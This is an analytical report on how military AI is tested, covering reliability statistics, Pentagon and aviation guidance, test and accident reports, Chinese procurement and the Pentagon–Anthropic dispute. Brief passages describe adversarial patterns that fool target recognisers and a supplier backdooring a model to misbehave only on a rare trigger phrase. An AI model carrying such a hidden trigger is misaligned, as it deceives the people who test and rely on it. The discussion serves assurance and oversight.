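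The trials must resemble combat. Suppose the drone identifies vehicles correctly 99.9% of the time in the desert and 70% of the time in snow. If testers run all 299 trials in the desert, it has a 74% chance of passing every one, even though it would misidentify three in ten vehicles in snow. More desert trials would make the desert estimate more precise but would not measure the drone's accuracy in snow.

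The trials must also be independent. Testers may collect 299 images from 13 flights, 23 from each. If the light and background on a given flight make the software right about all 23 or wrong about all 23, they have only 13 independent trials. Thirteen successes demonstrate a reliability of only about 79% at 95% confidence. And if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes the same 299 images, its success on those images is no longer good evidence of how it will perform on new ones.

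An enemy chooses some of the inputs the software receives. Suppose a certain pattern of paint defeats the software but appears on only one vehicle in 100,000. A random sample of 299 vehicles has about a 0.3% chance of including it, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every vehicle. The automated searches in the Department of Defense's guidebook are much more likely to find such weaknesses, but their results cannot be used in the formula. Finding five failures in 1,000 attempts does not establish a failure rate of 0.5%, because the search favours inputs that are likely to cause failures. A more skilled opponent might also find weaknesses that the search missed.

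When a model is retrained, testers have to start counting successful trials again. The guidebook states that engineers generally cannot predict how much retraining will change a model's performance, so 299 successes by the old version do not demonstrate the reliability of the new one. A force that replaced its model every month would need 3,588 successful trials a year to keep demonstrating 99% reliability, and 35,940 to keep demonstrating 99.9%. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for delivering new commercial models makes this a practical problem. Old results still help testers decide where to look for faults, and the department recommends keeping all of them. But testers can add them to new results only if they have good reason to think the two versions behave alike.

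Finally, testers need a right answer to compare with the system's output. The drone's testers can walk up to a vehicle and check what it is, but testers may have no such check for a program that predicts an enemy's next move or recommends a plan. For such cases, the Department of Defense suggests "metamorphic" tests, in which testers don't need to know the right answer, only how it should change, if at all, when the input changes. For example, rotating a picture slightly should not change the system's answer from "lorry" to "radar". These tests can reveal inconsistency, but a model that is consistently wrong will pass them.

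### European guidance and the aviation standard

Britain, India and Japan have told their forces to test AI, but detailed public instructions are harder to find outside the United States. The closest comparison comes from civil aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued a 283-page guidance paper on machine learning. It covers "Level 1" applications, which enhance what people can do, and "Level 2" applications, in which people and machines work as a team. Like the Pentagon's guidebook, it treats both how a model learned and how it performs as evidence.

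Manufacturers are also writing a standard for certifying machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. SAE International, an engineering standards body based in the United States, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019. The committee first explained why the existing standards were not enough, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. Those standards assume that people write the software and can trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can trace the numbers inside a trained model that way. The industry still wants the technology because it may solve problems, such as seeing in poor visibility, that conventional engineering cannot readily solve (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025, *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*).

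The standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. In mid-2025 EUROCAE aimed to publish it by the end of that year. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides from August 2025, moved the date to June 2026 and reported that the committee was working through about 1,800 ballot comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's web page, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

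The committee's chairs come from Airbus and Thales, which both sell military equipment. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also mentions a partnership with the European Defence Agency and a technical cooperation agreement with NATO. These ties don't commit any military to using the standard, but a firm that builds both civil and military aircraft would have an obvious reason to reuse the evidence.

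The draft and the Pentagon's guidebook ask for much of the same evidence but differ over change, enemies and people.

| Subject | Pentagon guidebook | Draft aviation standard, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Evidence that it is correct and covers the mission | Data requirements set for the whole system |
| Performance | Average and worst case, measured separately | Performance at agreed thresholds, with a stated acceptable error |
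| Development | Records of the data and model, and of how developers made them | Development objectives and records that depend on the effect on safety |
| Possible harm | Hazards identified and, where possible, proved not to occur | A hazard assessment, which can rule out use of the standard |
| Learning in service | Expected, with repeated testing | Excluded |
| Enemy action | Included, with details left to a cyber guide | Information security left to a separate document |
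| Human users | Included, though some measures are missing | Left to a separate document |

The aviation committee has made its task easier by limiting its first edition to models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not adapt afterwards. Engineers grade aircraft functions from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety, and the draft cannot be used for functions graded A or B. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a released model as ordinary software that either qualifies or does not. This suits the reliability calculation because aircraft fly the same version that passed.

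A military could adopt the same limits for a system that predicts when an engine needs repair. It would find them much harder to accept for target recognition, where mistakes can kill and an enemy can work out how to defeat a model that never changes. The committee's hazard grades also cover only the safety of flight, and not the harm done when a weapon functions correctly but hits the wrong vehicle.

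### Systems the guides cannot yet test

The Department of Defense wrote in a February 2025 guidebook that testing of generative AI was "still in its infancy". One difficulty is that people use language models for tasks that nobody trained the models to do. The guidebook notes that ChatGPT's ability to write programs somewhat surprised its developers. Testers therefore have to find out how well a model does the intended task and which other tasks it can do reliably. A staff officer might use the same model to summarise a report and to plan a river crossing, and 299 good summaries would not show whether the model can plan the crossing reliably.

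Engineers can test a retrained system before they release it, but a system that learns during operations keeps changing. If a drone learns from every flight, each trial tests a slightly different drone, and the one used in combat may match none of them. The guidebook says testers must allow for performance that changes over time and should recheck the worst case as well as the average. But its discussion of how people and machines work together excludes machines that actively learn. EUROCAE does not plan to publish even its analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until June 2027. Burenok's warning against letting a system change its own algorithms therefore concerns a problem that the American and European guides have not solved either.

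Groups of interacting systems may be the hardest to test. Ten drones form 45 pairs and 100 drones form 4,950, not counting larger groups. Updates add more combinations. A force that links five kinds of system, with four versions of each in service, could have 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 299 times would take more than 300,000 trials. The Department of Defense recommends "free-play" exercises, in which all participants can act without a script, and advises testers to investigate anything unexpected. It also reports that there is no ready-made measure of emergence, and it expects the problem to remain difficult "for the foreseeable future".

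These admissions are stronger evidence than most published worries, because the test office gains little by telling programme managers that it lacks a method they need. Chinese authors complain that their country lacks standards for testing AI, but the American guidance also leaves much unfinished.

### Whether testing can be good enough

Defenders of testing argue that a commander needs enough evidence to justify a particular use, and that this evidence can come from many sources. They do not claim that anyone can test every situation. Jin and Kapusta (2025), of the Department of Defense and the research organisation MITRE, apply this idea in a proposed framework where developers make specific claims about a system, such as that it will not fire outside a given area, and support each with evidence. The aim is to field useful AI quickly without overlooking critical risks.

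Simulation and mathematical proof can each supply some of the evidence. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended exploring thousands of cases in simulation and then running real tests to check that the simulation was right. The Department of Defense cites a tool that proved safety properties of a neural network with 10,000 neurons, which is large enough for some safety-critical uses but far smaller than a language model.

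Runtime assurance can make a system safer even if its model stays imperfect. Suppose a drone's model picks the wrong vehicle in 2% of cases. A monitor catches 90% of these errors but also interrupts 5% of correct identifications, and the drone breaks off its attack whenever the monitor interrupts. Wrong attacks then fall from 2% to 0.2% of cases, but the drone also abandons a correct attack in about 4.9%. Many commanders would accept that tradeoff, and testers can measure both rates.

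Better organisation might also help. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, argues that rigorous methods of testing military AI are more critical than ever. The *2025 Annual Report* from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, promises to overhaul test policy and make more use of data from contractors, earlier tests and actual operations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned to revise its weapons-testing policies by the end of the year.

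One objection to all these methods is that they depend on someone having foreseen the problem. A simulation contains only the features its designers put in, and a model may react to a feature they left out because no human would notice it. A proof covers only the dangers that engineers wrote down. The monitor in the example caught 90% of the errors in testing, but if the enemy finds a decoy that the monitor classes as familiar, it may miss every error that decoy causes. The guidebook quotes the Pentagon's AI office as saying it can be "difficult, if not impossible" to work out which operational conditions are likely to cause failures.

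Civilian experience lends this some support. The guidebook describes a self-driving car that hit an articulated bus in San Francisco, where such buses are common, and lists inadequate testing among the causes. Better tests would have included the bus, but better testing is a much weaker safeguard against an enemy who studies the system and looks for whatever the testers left out.

The case for testing is therefore most convincing where a force can restrict what the system encounters and does, and where stopping is safe. A drone that searches a small area for one kind of vehicle and turns back when in doubt comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. A ship's defensive gun does not, because holding fire may let a missile through. A language model that drafts plans for any kind of operation is even further from meeting them, although an officer who checks its work can prevent some of the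 harm.

Such restrictions also have to survive a war, when commanders will want to use the system in places and against targets that nobody tested.

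## Test reports and accidents

Engineers and officers who write about military AI mostly predict how it will fail. Test and accident reports describe what happened when people used a particular system, so they provide a check on those predictions. One of the fullest public series comes from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, which must by law report on its tests every year. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers October 2024 to September 2025. The report has chapters for each armed service but none for AI, and the entries discussed below do not specify whether the software uses machine learning. They are still useful because an unmanned boat or a program that advises commanders can fail in many of the same ways with or without machine learning.

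DOT&E calls a system operationally effective if a unit equipped with it can carry out its missions, suitable if it is reliable and usable enough for service, and survivable if it can withstand attack, including cyberattack.

### Unmanned and automated systems in the 2026 report

Five of the entries concern unmanned vehicles or software that advises commanders.

| System | Evidence by September 2025 | Problem reported | What is missing |
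|---|---|---|---|
| Air Launched Effects, small drones released from aircraft | None from operational use; the Army cancelled a demonstration | Immature technology | Any evaluation of how the drones perform |
| Unmanned boat for hunting and sweeping mines | Earlier tests, but none during the year | Sweeping system unsuitable | A verdict on the whole mine-clearing package |
| MQ-25, a drone that refuels aircraft from a carrier | Flights by a company prototype | Prototype too different from the planned aircraft | Operational tests of the real aircraft |
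| MQ-4C Triton, a high-altitude surveillance drone | Tests during development | Weaknesses in collecting signals intelligence | An initial operational test |
| Cloud-Based Command and Control, air-defence software | Eight developmental tests and one operational assessment | Immature software, which delayed the assessment | Results of the assessment |

Air Launched Effects come closest to the swarms that Chinese and American writers worry about. The drones are meant to find enemy air defences, deceive them, jam them or strike them. A team should be able to redistribute tasks without an operator's direct intervention when it loses or gains a drone. The Army planned a demonstration for the summer of 2024 but cancelled it because the technology was immature. It then moved the programme to a faster route for urgent needs, and DOT&E stopped overseeing it in July 2025. The Army may still test the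 drones thoroughly, but the entry contains no evidence of how they behave as a swarm.

The MQ-25 shows why old test results may not apply to a new version. In December 2022 the Navy decided to base its case for production on flights that a Boeing prototype had made between 2019 and 2021. DOT&E judged this inadequate because the prototype differed from the planned aircraft in its internal structure, fuel system and communications. Boeing had also flown it from its own ground station instead of the Lockheed Martin one that the fleet will use. The Navy received its first proper test aircraft in May 2025, and DOT&E approved a new test strategy that November.

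The Navy has put other systems into service before testing them fully. In the Middle East it is replacing old minesweepers and helicopters with a package carried by a newer class of ship. The package includes the unmanned boat and two devices used from crewed helicopters, one to detect mines by laser and one to destroy them. DOT&E has rated the boat's sweeping system unsuitable since 2022. DOT&E cannot judge whether the whole package is effective, because the Navy fielded the helicopter devices in 2016 without an initial operational test and has since supplied too little data from the fleet. The Navy has said it does not intend to run the missing tests.

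In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy nevertheless certified that the package, together with other mine-clearing forces, meets requirements in the region. Both judgements could be right, since a system may work well without enough data to prove it, though crews sailing through a minefield would want that proof.

The Navy has also continued to field new versions of the Triton drone without operational testing. Immature systems that prevented the Triton's initial operational test in 2023 still prevent realistic tests of its main missions. DOT&E evaluated one of the new versions in a classified report.

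Cloud-Based Command and Control combines data into a single picture of the airspace over the United States and Canada, and is meant to offer automated decision aids. It probably presents the greatest risk of automation bias of the five systems. The commands responsible for that airspace were due to decide by the end of 2025 whether to accept the software, but DOT&E did not plan to publish its evaluation until early 2026. The commands could presumably use the Air Force testers' own results. The annual report does not include how often the automated advice was right or whether operators noticed when it was wrong.

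### Conditions that testers could not reproduce

DOT&E complains that test plans often cover too few environments and leave out arctic and tropical conditions. It also lists safety restrictions, computer networks that are off-limits to cyber testers, and unvalidated simulations.

Simulation has a mixed record as a substitute for live tests. In the introduction to its previous report, DOT&E credited a simulator with making adequate tests of the F-35 fighter possible, because it could create dense enemy defences that no outdoor range could reproduce. The Army had less success with simulation when it tested a new air-defence launcher from July to November 2024. For most of the engagements that soldiers ordered in simulation, the computer model did not simulate the missile's flight at all. DOT&E discarded that part of the trial and had only two live missile flights to judge effectiveness.

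The same trial had more ordinary problems. Communications between the launcher and its command centre often failed, and hydraulic leaks in the reloading cranes prevented 30 of 52 planned reloads. The Army still sent prototypes to South Korea in the following months, presumably because it thought an imperfect defence was better than none.

Testers are also experimenting with deception. At a 2025 contest in which teams used small drones to identify targets, a centre run by DOT&E supplied inflatable decoys. The annual report describes the contest but does not give the results, including how many decoys the teams mistook for real targets.

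Methods for testing AI against cyberattack are less mature. In October 2024 DOT&E's cyber assessors took part in an event at a naval research centre that paired AI-enabled tools for attack and defence. They also held three working groups on the methods and equipment needed for such assessments. DOT&E completed a report for a Senate committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack, but the annual report's executive summary gives only its title.

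DOT&E says that measuring operators' workload, fatigue and frustration is more important than ever as AI spreads, and that surveys are often the only way to do it. Surveys are better suited to measuring fatigue than automation bias, because operators may not realise they have accepted a bad recommendation. Testers could measure automation bias by deliberately inserting wrong recommendations and counting how often operators follow them.

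### Two years of results

DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) allows a rough comparison. The figures below cover all kinds of weapons and military software, not just AI.

| DOT&E's findings | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems under oversight at year's end | 265 | 173 |
| Testing judged adequate | 18 of 28 (64%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| Operationally effective | 7 of 13 (54%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
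| Operationally suitable | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Survivable | 3 of 11 (27%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

The apparently serious fall in effectiveness is based on very few systems. If systems in both years were equally likely to pass, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 44% of the time. The figure for suitability is about 11%, which is more suggestive but still weak evidence. DOT&E also evaluated different systems each year, so the results cannot show whether any particular system got better or worse.

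DOT&E's oversight list shrank by about a third, but part of that drop came from merging entries rather than removing programmes from oversight. To qualify, a programme generally has to be expensive, attract high-level interest or provide a critical military capability. A cheap drone or a commercial language model might meet none of these conditions, even if thousands of soldiers used it.

Fast programmes can also go unreviewed while they remain on the list. In 2024, 97 programmes were using a quick route for prototypes and early fielding. DOT&E reviewed the test strategies of 45 and found 8 inappropriate, mainly because they did not provide enough resources for realistic tests. It did not review the other 52, whose strategies were unfinished or unavailable.

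DOT&E's manual on operational testing of AI only came out in December 2024, so testers must have planned many of the tests in the 2026 report without it. DOT&E now wants more staff who can measure the risks of AI, although GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) records that in May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office to cut civilian staff.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Some of the best-documented failures of military automation are older than modern machine learning. The American Patriot air-defence system uses rules written by engineers to classify what its radar detects. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

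The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the classification rules were too broad, because they covered many such missiles from around the world instead of the threat expected from Iraq. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications, so its crew had less help from other units in checking what the radar showed.

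On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 fighter. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the operators saw what looked like a ballistic missile but was a false track, probably caused by interference between Patriot radars. Their commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it could attack once the launchers were ready.

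The software's specification and the crew's training both contributed to the accident. The Tornado met the software's criteria for a missile, so the software classified it as one, as its designers had specified. Verification, which Prokofiev proposes, would not have helped, because the specification was wrong. The crew could have overruled the software, but they had little time and the Army had trained them to trust it. The Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, criticised this largely automatic way of operating and recommended giving the operators more control.

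The board also pointed out that Patriot batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. If software misclassifies a friendly aircraft once per million observations, three million observations will produce three errors on average. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, which is more than any army could run live.

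### Collisions in American drone-boat trials

Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents during recent US Navy trials. Off California, an unmanned boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix its software, another unmanned boat hit its side and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, an unmanned boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water.

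A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had both contributed, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Reuters obtained video of the boats colliding, so the collision is well established. The explanation is less certain because it comes from an unnamed source, not a published investigation. If the explanation is right, the accidents resemble the failures that, according to the Pentagon's guidebook, are to be expected when engineers combine parts that work separately, and they also match Chinese complaints about unmanned boats built without common standards.

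### AI and targeting in recent wars

Errors are harder to document in war than in tests. To show that AI caused a mistaken strike, an investigator would need to know what the software recommended, what the analyst saw and changed, and what the target really was. Armed forces usually classify the first two, and the third may be impossible to establish after an explosion.

In April 2024, during Israel's war in Gaza, the magazine *+972* quoted six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said the army used a program called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. They said the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong, and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds checking a target. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The 10% figure is an allegation, though a detailed one from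 people who said they had used the program.

The officers said that the army had checked a sample, found the errors and used the program anyway. By their account, the figure, if accurate, describes errors the army knew about rather than a hidden software fault. More testing would have measured the error rate more precisely but would not have changed the decision to accept it. If officers took only 20 seconds, they could hardly have corrected many mistakes, so the main failure would have been in how the army used the software.

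DOT&E's latest report covers the year to September 2025, so it does not include the 2026 campaign against Iran. The Chinese defence ministry's criticism of American AI in that campaign does not establish that an algorithm made a mistake. A mistaken strike in a campaign that used AI does not show that the AI was at fault either, because analysts may have entered an old address, or a commander may have attacked despite a correct warning. An accurate strike is equally weak evidence that the software works, because an analyst may have corrected its recommendation first.

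### Failures predicted and failures found

The reports support several predictions in journals and guides. Officers and engineers in several countries worry that systems will face conditions unlike those they were tested in, and DOT&E finds test plans that leave out whole climates. The guidebook warns that a chemical-weapon detector may raise too many false alarms, and the makers of a real American detector have had to change its algorithms to reduce them. DOT&E stopped overseeing that detector in July 2025, before soldiers had confirmed that the changes worked.

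DOT&E tested MedCOP, a program that shows commanders the medical situation across a theatre of war. It found that units near the front did not consistently enter their data, so senior users had incomplete information. Such gaps could have a similar effect on software that relies on the data to the false readiness reports Lim warns about in China, although DOT&E does not accuse anyone of lying.

The Patriot shootdowns fit the predictions about how people behave. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the guidebook for developmental testers, lists "calibrated trust" among the areas where testing is critical. Trust is calibrated when operators trust a system about as much as it deserves. The destruction of the Tornado, more than twenty years earlier, is a clear example of too much trust.

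Data poisoning, hallucination and adversarial patches that fool a target recogniser have also been predicted, but the entries described above contain no case of them. This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because several of the systems have not had an operational test, the methods for attacking AI are still under development, and DOT&E would probably classify a weakness that an enemy could exploit.

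The journals give much less attention to the most common problem among the five systems, which was not being ready for a realistic test. Immature technology or software delayed or prevented tests of Air Launched Effects, the Triton and the air-defence software. Engineers can write about adversarial examples without access to a weapon, but only people inside a programme may know that its software is late. The journals may therefore overstate exotic failures relative to ordinary ones.

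### The missing Chinese and Russian reports

China and Russia do not publish reports like DOT&E's. Their forces presumably test weapons, and some officers must know which failed, but outsiders cannot compare the results with American ones. The difference in publication does not show which country's systems work better.

Suppose two countries each test 20 systems, and 10 fail in each country. If only one country publishes its results, a reader will find 10 failures there and none in the other, although the failure rates were the same. If the secretive country later publishes three successful trials, the comparison becomes even more misleading.

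News coverage has the same bias. Reporters who learn of an American drone accident can question officials, and members of Congress can demand an explanation. Russian law and Chinese censorship discourage such reporting. The Central Military Commission's warning about fabricated training results suggests that even China's internal records may be unreliable.

American openness has limits too. DOT&E puts many of its assessments in classified reports, including those of the Triton and the new air-defence launcher. A foreign analyst can learn that the Triton has trouble collecting signals intelligence but not which signals it misses. Publication may also influence what rivals write. Burenok's evidence of harm came from American operations, and Chinese or Russian engineers looking for a documented failure to cite will often find an American one easier to obtain and safer to discuss than one from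 their own forces.

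## Procurement records, testing budgets and company filings

When a military spends money or gives up something it values to reduce a risk, that is better evidence that it takes the risk seriously than an article or a guide, which costs little to publish. Chinese purchasing requests show the PLA trying to buy protection against deception and jamming, but they reveal little about testing or explainability. The Pentagon has cut the office that oversees operational testing, and it has also removed a capable language model because it distrusted the supplier.

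### What the PLA asks suppliers for

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick out the requests related to AI, had the model translate them, and read a large subset themselves. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes collecting and labelling data. The paper concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles and training to later papers. The requests are no longer online and the paper does not cite them individually, so outsiders cannot easily check how the researchers interpreted them.

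The PLA requested software to track ships, submarines and satellites, to combine data from many sensors, and to predict political unrest from news and social media. It also requested a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once, but none of its requests was for a major weapon.

Probasco and colleagues do not report how often the requests mention reliability, explainability or testing. They chose not to count requests by technique or task, because some are too vague to classify and others cover several tasks. Readers can still compare their examples with the concerns raised in Chinese journals.

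| Worry in Chinese journals | Related requests that Probasco and colleagues describe |
|---|---|
| Deception by false images and signals | A deepfake detector with four detection models and three benchmark datasets; software that sees through camouflage |
| Jamming | Algorithms to counteract enemy interference |
| Back doors | AI tools to detect them in networks |
| Scarce data | Collection and storage of large amounts of ocean data |
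| Opaque models | None |
| Inadequate testing of AI | Benchmarks for the deepfake detector; none for software that advises commanders |

The PLA seems most willing to pay for remedies that also make its forces more capable. Software that can detect camouflaged objects is harder to fool and also finds more targets. The PLA has asked for tools to make deepfakes as well as detect them, so its interest is not purely defensive. Explainability has a less obvious military benefit, which may be why it is missing from the examples.

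However, the gaps in the table are weak evidence of neglect. The researchers selected examples to illustrate the capabilities the PLA wants, and they had no access to classified contracts. The PLA often uses public requests to reach commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry, and it may leave the testing of sensitive systems to its own institutes. Courses that teach officers to question a machine would probably fall under the training requests that the paper leaves out.

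Some requests set performance standards. At least one called for cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. Testers would need about 30 million independent trials without an error to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, so a buyer can write such a figure into a contract without having any practical way to check it.

Many requests gave suppliers only three to six months and offered fairly small budgets. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is building prototypes and may not expect each one to succeed. This could be a sensible approach to unreliable technology, since a failed prototype costs little and may expose a fault early. But a six-month project cannot test a target recogniser in both summer and winter, and the requests did not show whether the PLA tests successful prototypes further before fielding them. Many requests also required bidders to have been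 in business for at least three years, which may screen out some unreliable suppliers along with promising new ones.

Probasco and colleagues connect the demand for decision-support software to the PLA's distrust of its own officers. Lim contrasts this distrust with *PLA Daily*'s insistence on human command. None of the requests that Probasco and colleagues quote gives distrust of officers as a reason, and a force with excellent officers might also want help with more data than people can read.

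### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E's civilian staff and told the office to stop any work that was redundant or that the law did not require. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and the order left it with 30.

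GAO examined the effects in its report of 30 June 2026, which shows where the posts went.

| Authorised civilian posts at DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
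| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89 posts, 37 fewer than the 126 in press accounts. The missing posts may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. Military Times reports that one of them handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Its loss may therefore matter more for AI than the total does. Cyber assessment, which would include attacks on AI systems, has recovered almost completely.

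The office's oversight list had shrunk to 173 programmes, but its staff had shrunk proportionally more. It had about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cut and almost four in January 2026. (With the lower figure of 89 posts, the starting ratio would be about three.) These ratios are rough because the posts include administrators but exclude military staff and contractors. GAO found that a stoppage on one support contract also interrupted access to test data for about two months.

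Programmes on the Pentagon's fast track for prototypes and early fielding receive the least scrutiny. DOT&E's funding for fiscal 2024 included $10.6 million to oversee more of them. By February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to Military Times. Staff told GAO they feared that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid tests the law would otherwise require. They also warned that soldiers might receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

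Those staff had lost colleagues and taken on more work, so they had reason to emphasise the harm, but they are also best placed to know which programmes they no longer have time to examine. GAO reports a greater risk but does not identify a weapon that reached soldiers with a fault the office would otherwise have caught.

The Pentagon sent GAO technical comments on the draft, and GAO published no formal rebuttal. DOT&E was still analysing its workload in June 2026, after Congress asked about it. The Pentagon accepted seven of the 13 recommendations on test policy in an earlier GAO report, partly accepted five and rejected one, so it has not rejected better testing in principle.

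None of these figures is specific to AI, and cutting oversight does not necessarily cut testing, because the armed services run most tests themselves. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, doubted that the Air Force's own test centre would have the influence to get faults fixed. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, he credited DOT&E's annual report with attracting attention from the press and Congress.

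Hegseth openly defended this trade-off in November 2025, when he announced that the Pentagon would accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in operations. The AI strategy made a similar case for speed two months later. On this view, a soldier with an imperfect weapon is safer than one still waiting for a better one. That may be true of a drone that sometimes fails to take off, but it is harder to accept for software that picks the wrong target, because the soldier may not notice the error.

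### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has acted much more forcefully on a different worry, that a supplier might influence a model the armed forces depend on. In 2026 it excluded Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude language models, from its supply chain. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

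Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare partly because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given how grave a mistake could be. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told the department that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company also described the restrictions as part of its founding purpose, so better test results might not have settled the dispute. Hegseth called the concerns understandable but would not let a supplier hold a veto over the department. After Anthropic refused a final demand in February 2026, Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk.

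Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the technical reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that it was a black box that might contain hidden biases or back doors.

Anthropic replied that it cannot see the department's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A deployed model does not change, so to update it Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this account in the California case and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

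These facts resolve the concern that a supplier could interfere in the middle of an operation, but other risks remain. A fixed model can become less accurate when an enemy changes tactics, which the Pentagon's guidebook calls drift. A supplier could also train a replacement model to misbehave only when it receives a rare phrase, which ordinary tests would be unlikely to include. The January strategy calls for new commercial models within 30 days, so testers have less time to find such a flaw. But every supplier poses this risk, so it does not explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

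On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and doubted that officials really feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei in an email about a contract, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

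A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a case under a different law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for excluding Claude. The law in the California case refers to sabotage by an "adversary", but the majority held that the law in the Washington case requires no hostile motive and that its application depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". That quotation comes from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate and deceptive subversion, and objected that the majority's reading could treat an openly stated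 contract term as a security risk.

The courts also disagreed about the motive. The appeals majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that the department had kept negotiating while Amodei publicly called for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when the company refused the contract term. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer had argued the government could simply decline to buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs.

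On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon's leaders care who controls a model. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and was willing to lose them, although other suppliers were available. The dispute is much weaker evidence that the leaders thought Claude would malfunction. In his memo, Michael attributes the rise in risk to the contract talks and the company's statements to the press, and he cites no failed test.

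The PLA's buyers appear to have accepted a similar dependence. Probasco and colleagues found requests for advanced chips designed by the American companies NVIDIA and AMD, even though Chinese military authors worry about back doors. At least for small experimental projects, the buyers may value performance more than independence from a rival's suppliers.

### Warnings to investors

Companies that sell AI to armed forces reveal little about its faults in their warnings to shareholders, though they should know those faults well. Microsoft, which supplies software to the Pentagon, warned in its 2018 annual report that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and that datasets may be insufficient or biased. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the American military, used the same words about algorithms and nearly the same words about data in its 2020 share prospectus. The repetition suggests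 that lawyers reused a tested formula, and does not show that engineers at the two firms independently found the same fault.

Lawyers try to list every risk in company filings, so a warning in one does not show how often the firm expects failures, which product might fail, or in what conditions.

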